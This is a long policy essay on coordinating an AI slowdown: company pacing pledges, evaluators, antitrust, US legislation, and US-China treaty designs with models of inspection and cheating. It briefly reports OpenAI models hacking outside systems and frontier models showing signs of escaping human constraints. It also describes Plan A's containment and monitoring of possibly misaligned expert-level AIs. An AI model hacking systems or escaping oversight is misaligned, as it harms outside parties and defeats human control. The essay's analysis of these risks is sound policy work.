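A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the loss from getting caught, *L*, is four times the gain, but the chance has to be above 80% if *L* is only a quarter of the gain. A voluntary agreement has no fines, so *L* consists mostly of embarrassment, lost staff or customers, and the risk that rivals stop holding back too.

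Karpf makes a similar objection. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf points out that the government requires them and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Without government enforcement, he expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since they would not be independent if AI companies or their investors did. And if they earned a fraction of what the staff beside them earn, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

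Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to be a real check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last point is hard to dispute while access is voluntary. Evaluators are still useful, because a company that threw them out would alert its rivals and the public. But because companies can withdraw access, evaluators are best at confirming the good behaviour of those that want others to see it.

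In September, Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, and his November essay warned that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". A legal requirement would prevent companies from revoking evaluators' access, but it would not settle who pays for the evaluations.

### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to compete less, which can violate antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally challenging. He suggested that the US government could issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

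Six days after these exchanges, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that customers would get less for their money as a result. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

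The suit relies on the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The act allows companies to reach the same decision separately, so the plaintiffs have to show that the four leaders made an agreement rather than just voiced the same opinion. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. Rivals need clear public promises to trust one another, but those promises are also the most useful evidence for anyone who wants to prove a conspiracy. The September endorsements were so vague that they were of little use for coordination, though their vagueness is probably a good defence in court.

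A safety motive may not protect a more definite agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A pact to develop AI more slowly could face the same difficulty, whereas an agreement on how to test models limits competition much less. Evan Miller, a lawyer, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special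 protection.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

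A company can consistently want both a law and permission to coordinate with its competitors, since it might want to coordinate while Congress is still debating the law. But it is reasonable to suspect a financial motive. Companies that slow down together can spend less on research without losing customers to each other, so the same agreement could make AI safer and its developers richer. A broad antitrust exemption would let the companies decide how far the agreement served safety and how far it served profit. If the government set the pace instead, they would not need an agreement among themselves.

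### Revenue and the stock market

Slowing down also means giving up income or telling investors to wait for it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own stock-market launch, and Altman said the company could do its safety work better while private. But it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A private company doesn't have a share price that moves daily on the stock market, but its investors still expect it to grow.

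Investors did not punish Anthropic for its first delay. When Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pretraining its next model, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, compared with $83 when it went public (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Perhaps shareholders value a reputation for safety, or perhaps they thought a six-week delay wouldn't affect profits. We can't tell which from one morning's trading, and it is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay.

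In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that delayed alone, even briefly, could lose customers. If they all delayed at once, each would lose much less, but they have no lawful and reliable way to arrange this without the government.

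### The White House accord

Washington was not eager to help. President Trump dismissed the need for new guardrails two days after Amodei's essay, but on 29 September he hosted the heads of the industry and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The six companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

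1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

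The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is harder for executives to keep safety problems from a board committee that hears directly from auditors. But the committee is part of the company, so its reports do little to help a rival judge whether the company is keeping its word.

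The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which gives them a place to coordinate, but a president's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

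The accord covers part of what Amodei asked for in September. Its outside auditors could become embedded evaluators, and its common standards are half of his second step. It omits the other half, a limit on the rate of progress, which is not surprising because the companies had no agreed definition of such a limit and it posed the greatest legal risk to them.

### Rivals outside the group

An agreement between American companies restrains only those that join it. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts that this limits what democracies can do by themselves. He wrote that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than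 six to twelve months.

Part of the American industry was sceptical too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented from the September plan before signing the accord. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down, so a limit on compute would reduce its sales. It can also make coordination harder without building a frontier model, by supplying companies that stay outside an agreement.

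A lead of six to twelve months is enough for the short delays that companies have tried, but the AI Futures Project considers it far too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, because he does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. On this view, voluntary coordination between American companies can at best gain time for an agreement with China. Amodei says little about such an agreement in his November essay, and Lifland takes this as a sign that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough.

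### From pledges to a law

Amodei now wants Congress to do what the companies could not do by themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
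- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test every frontier model, and the government can block its release, its training or its internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, so that AI does not end up building its successors without human involvement.
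- **Pacing the frontier.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry, by blocking models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

A law like this would remove several of the obstacles by defining what slowing down means, binding companies that don't volunteer, penalizing cheating, and making a private pact unnecessary. It would not bind foreign developers, which is why Amodei combines it with export controls and better protection against theft. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything the new Democratic majority passed. Democrats would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

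Anthropic has meanwhile taken steps of its own. Besides delaying pretraining, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It has confined its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It waits 14 days before using a new model to build later ones, except for safety and security research. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

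Critics see this as a way for established companies to protect themselves. On 12 September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their talk of pacing would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Karpf, from the opposite side of politics, makes a similar argument. He thinks Amodei consistently favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests Anthropic already runs, and that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

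OpenAI's second pause in training and Anthropic's delay have each partly met Sacks's challenge. Some of Amodei's proposals are also strange choices for a company seeking protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with federal rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. The proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small competitors would be exempt.

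A weaker version of Karpf's argument still holds. A challenger that reached the frontier would face the full burden of complying just when it began to threaten the leaders, while Anthropic already has the staff and procedures to comply. But a rule can benefit an incumbent and still make AI safer, so it is better to judge the rule by what it would force the incumbent to do. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A company would ask for a law stricter than its own practice if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, but also if it expected the law never to pass.

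Other critics find the steps too small. In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, when one should stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that models would reach a dangerous level of capability six generations after rapid self-improvement starts. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add twelve weeks.

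### Whether anything slowed

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the pledges, but the AI Futures Project has modelled it. If a developer kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the legal wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

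METR's measurements from November show no sign of a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled human would need. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

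METR also analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

METR's November measurements are a weak test of the September pledges. Developers need months to train and test a model, and much of the work on the models METR measured came before the pledges. Ten weeks is also too short for a slowdown to show clearly. If the companies had slowed progress on 12 September so that time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, and the effect had been immediate, time horizons would have been only about 20% shorter by 20 November, when METR reported, than without the change. A difference that small is easy to miss when models vary so much. The effects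 of Anthropic's delay can't show up until the company finishes the model it plans to start in January.

The companies' actions in the meantime are more informative. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the recent leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic did delay some of their work, but neither delay depended on a rival doing the same, so the companies were not slowing down together.

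## What an agreement between governments would need

A government can force every developer on its territory to hold back, which no company can do to its rivals. It can't force developers abroad to do so, so restraint in both the United States and China needs a deal between them. Two groups have worked out in detail what such a deal might contain.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes year by year how a deal could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this deal, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

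### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China and open to all countries. The two leading countries would form its executive council, which would decide by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections.

The draft bans any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers had already exceeded the 10^24 limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People can keep using existing models, but nobody can use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

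To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move their chips to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Somebody could still break the rules with a small hidden cluster, but it would be slow. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to reach the banned level.

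The draft restricts research too, because better algorithms would undermine a limit on operations. The number of operations needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After five more years at that rate, a training run of the largest permitted size could achieve what would now take 243 times as many operations. Governments would prohibit research that advances general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations.

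Countries outside the coalition would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions. They could then disrupt the project by other means, which could include sabotage or force.

The halt could end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Ending it would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to carry on development. The halt would be easy to prolong because either country on the two-member council could block a higher limit, even if the other thought the conditions had been met.

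Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing losses on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers they could abuse. They answer that the present course is more dangerous for liberty, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live under the new surveillance for a long time to avoid a danger that wasn't imminent.

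Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until AI is more obviously dangerous, because nobody can predict at what size of training run a model becomes dangerous. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes far more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues are less confident about their decision to allow existing chips to be kept. A country that left the treaty could use them to start training at once, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take it a decade or more.

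### Plan A

The AI Futures Project also wants to track nearly every chip, but it would let AI become much more capable before stopping. Its plan has five stages:

1. In 2029 the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that both can audit. Frontier training stops until January 2030, when both are confident that nobody can steal the models.
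3. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two countries raise together.
4. In 2035 they pause at AI on the level of top human experts, and use it to work on alignment.
5. In 2040, if they are confident that these AIs are aligned, they restart development and go on to superintelligence.

Because the AIs of the fourth stage might be misaligned, the plan keeps them in guarded data centres whose connections are too slow to copy a model out, and has people and other AIs monitor them. Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to count on AIs to solve alignment. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve it, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

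The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the project would not simply halt for fifty years. Treaties break down, a hidden project might eventually succeed, and better chips and algorithms might let a university laboratory train a dangerous system. Other dangers that AI could help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would also continue during a halt.

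The head of the project, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even if governments adopted Plan A, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. According to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the project estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like it. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone but thinks every alternative is worse. However, in the online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project said in one reply that an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, might be better.

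| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | None | Stronger until 2035, then none until 2040 |
| Chips | Monitored in all but small clusters | Nearly all in data centres that both countries audit |
| Research on general AI | Prohibited | Public, with regulators slowing better algorithms |
| Who works on alignment | Mainly people | Mainly AIs |
| When development resumes | When it is safe, perhaps after decades | About 2040, or later if alignment is unsolved |

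### What inspectors can count

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres do what their owners report, and that nobody runs others in secret.

For the first job, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, compares two ways of tracking chips. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count the chips and install cameras. Devices on the chips could also prove the chips' location remotely. This would require fewer visits, but the technology is at an early stage, and an owner could decline to install the necessary update on a chip that nobody had found.

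Inspectors need to know where chips are and also be able to tell training from ordinary use, ideally without reading customers' data. Alexander expects equipment to distinguish the two to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report the project's estimate that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The second job is harder, because finding one hidden data centre would disprove the claim that there are none, but no number of inspections can fully prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, lists this asymmetry among the main challenges. The search is easier because only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them. Their sales records and the electricity use of large data centres would lead investigators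 to most of the existing stock. Alexander gives the project's estimate as 98.5%. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes a more detailed estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal and the United States enforced the rules competently.

The AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, six times slower. In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while open AI research uses about 100 million, or 200 times as many. If the guess holds across such a large gap, progress that takes the open projects a year would take the covert one about 60 years. At the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, where a tenfold cut slows the explosion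 only 3.5 times, it would take about 18 years. Stolen models or leaked algorithms could shorten this a great deal.

The scenario gives the covert project less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and advancing fast enough, and concludes that China would not find it worth trying. However, both countries could cheat, which would nearly double the chance that one of them succeeded. This is a better reason for concern than the objection, from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, that China might sign and cheat just to slow America down. That motive would make an attempt more likely, but the 10% is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

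### What they can't count

Governments have to monitor research on algorithms by watching people and publications rather than buildings, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues propose making this research illegal and looking for signs that someone has done it anyway. Inspectors would let companies use only methods from an approved list in medium-sized training runs, so they could detect a new technique when someone tried to apply it.

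By contrast, Plan A requires companies to publish their research. Kokotajlo thinks this would make dangerous practices easier to spot and help other countries catch up. Companies would also have less reason to do research, because they couldn't keep an advantage to themselves. One critic replied that people could use the published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Plan A also calls for regulators to hold back algorithmic progress.

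Another critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion doubts that regulators could manage this. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use but leaves out some details. Academics suspect the new method also makes the model smarter. By the time the American regulator raises this with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better product. The critic thinks such a system could at most halve the pace of progress, and that the companies most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage.

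*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticises the plan as a deal. In reply, one of the project's members defended leaving governance loose. He wrote that countries would have to muddle through case by case, but that with open research and a strong deterrent against leaving the deal, they would still do better than they do now. This may be true of most disputes, but it is a weak answer to the Indian example, in which muddling through is how the method spreads.

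### Why arms control is rare

Countries seldom limit their weapons by treaty even when both sides would benefit. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see how to attack or overtake the country being inspected.

This problem is severe for AI. A single data centre may hold a company's trade secrets, its customers' private data and software for the armed forces. A stolen model could be worth more to a rival than anything an inspector might learn about a missile. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would read code and data on site and could not take storage devices away, but they could still remember what they saw. Tools that check one narrow fact, such as whether a chip is training a model, without revealing anything else would therefore help an agreement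 more than additional inspectors would.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, shows that rivals can sometimes solve the problem. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and each had to retire more than 4,000 warheads. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify such a treaty separated three questions: whether the United States could collect the information, whether a given violation would matter militarily, and whether there would be time to respond. Missiles and bombers are large enough to count, and with thousands of warheads left on each side, a few hidden ones would have made little military difference.

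Chips can be counted, but even a small violation of an agreement might matter if it led to superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons anyway. The draft treaty on superintelligence would fail completely if even one country built superintelligence.

Even successful treaties end. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, by Alexander's count. An AI agreement that needs decades would have to outlast many changes of government, which is the best argument for a plan that makes quick use of the time it has.

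### How long cooperation pays

Gan's model of an agreement centres on the third question from 1989, whether there is time to respond. A leader and a follower both pause, and each can secretly start again. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats and gets away with it, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

These numbers come from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

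When a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0, as in a race. Compared with keeping to the pause, a cheater gains 0.7 if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. By the detection rule given earlier for companies, a country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of discovery in time is at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at a steady rate of *m* per month, and the country has *w* months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*m* × *w*). Reaching 32% takes a rate of 0.383/*w*, so halving the time to respond doubles the rate needed.

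Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing together instead of racing. So the agreement can hold only while

27 × 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5

or while there are at least 6.9 months to respond. At the start there are 12, the follower's catch-up time from Gan's earlier example. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster:

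| Months since the pause began | Months to respond | Monitoring cost per country | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months, although neither country has cheated and the gap between their AI systems hasn't changed. Cooperation lasts 25.5 months if the agreement also makes the follower do as much safety research as the leader, because a safer pause is worth more to both. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts at least 31.8 months. The model stops there because the planned three-year pause would then end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree.

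Governments that respond slowly have less time. If the country that discovers cheating needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. Closely matched rivals are also in a worse position. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original cost. An agreement could be possible at half that cost, so cheap monitoring is most valuable between near equals.

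Fear of catastrophe makes both countries want an agreement but makes it harder for them to enforce one. With the 75% risk from Gan's earlier scenario, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart. The leader's threat to restart is then not believable, so monitoring can't deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable, but by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much.

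The payoffs are invented, so the exact dates mean little. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the danger to security that Coe and Vaynman describe, which would make agreement harder. The monitoring in the model is only enough to deter cheating. It has a 32% chance of discovering a cheater, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10%, about the figure in Plan A, would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2 in the model's units, far more than either country gains. Plan A therefore needs inspections that are much cheaper than Gan assumes. They might be, since the project estimates that they would cost at most 1% of the price of a data centre.

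### Whether Plan A could last five years

Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The two countries would also be nearly equal by 2035, with open research and a common ceiling. Gan treats the case of nearly equal countries separately and asks how long a secret programme needs to build a decisive lead. If that takes 12 months at the start of a pause, it takes 3.9 months after two years. The same formula gives only 16 days after five years, and monitoring would have to cost about a thirteenth as much as in the example for both countries to keep paying for it. The comparison is loose, since Plan A would pause at a higher level of capability than Gan assumes.

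Plan A addresses this, however. The 16-day estimate assumes that a country can secretly use its whole programme, which it could hardly do if the other side audits nearly all its chips. Suppose it can use only a hidden 1.5% of the chips it had when the pause began, all of them for research. Under Gan's rule for how compute affects progress, gaining the same lead would then take about eight years. If the hidden stock instead grew as fast as the country's total, a programme that started five years into the pause would need only about three months. Whether the pause can last therefore depends heavily on inspectors accounting for new chips as they leave the factory, which is easier than finding old ones because there are so few factories.

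Counting chips does not slow a country that openly leaves the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, points out that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, then an explosion that began when the deal collapsed in 2033 would be 25 times faster than one without the deal. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, so a year's progress would take less than a day. With a factor of 3.5 instead of five, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, it would still be 12 times faster in 2033 and 150 times faster in 2040.

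Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mentions the project's remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would build new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down, so that both returned to roughly the compute they had before. This would give both a strong reason to stay in the deal, but it could also give a nervous government a reason to strike first. It also assumes that leaders would destroy trillions of dollars' worth of equipment during a crisis.

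A simpler remedy is to have fewer chips. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause that also froze the stock of chips would not run out in this way. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion would go further and destroy many existing chips, along with chip factories and their equipment. If the agreement then collapsed, he thinks returning to the frontier would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate again. He also trusts governments more to control physical objects than to control ideas.

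The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more if the world had destroyed the rest. The critic answered that chips tend to fail after about five years, and that spies would probably find the hidden project. Who is right depends mostly on how well governments could detect a small project over decades, and nobody has experience with that. The economic loss is clearer. Plan A would give people most of the benefits of expert-level AI in the 2030s, while a world without advanced chips would give them almost none.

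### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Neither government was close to signing anything like this. The Trump administration relied on voluntary commitments at home and chip controls abroad, and in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed the American debate about slowing down.

Chinese official language then became more alarmed. In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the think tank Carnegie, quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that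 Chinese leaders are unaware of the danger.

Alexander expects China to also want an agreement because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The Chinese government might therefore accept limits that would end the American lead. If he is right, the United States would be harder to persuade than China. American chip controls could make China keener on a deal, but they could also convince it that the United States only wants to win.

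The Super Intelligence Dialogue that the two countries agreed to in September is a much smaller step, and so is an incident hotline. A hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI had escaped or attacked foreign systems, before the other mistook the accident for a deliberate attack. It would not verify or limit anything, but it fits the first stage of the approach Scher and colleagues recommend, in which countries begin with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions as political support grows.

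Kokotajlo compares the cooperation that would have to follow an AI deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been hostile, and the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout, yet hundreds of officials on both sides coordinated every day. He expects an AI deal to need the same constant contact. He also sees a stronger motive for an AI deal than for nuclear arms control, because a country's own AI might turn on it, while its own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to.

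According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers get much of their progress from American research, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent. Under this plan, the United States could act without first negotiating a treaty. But it could lose its lead within months if China declined, so American officials would need to have the inspection equipment ready before they began.
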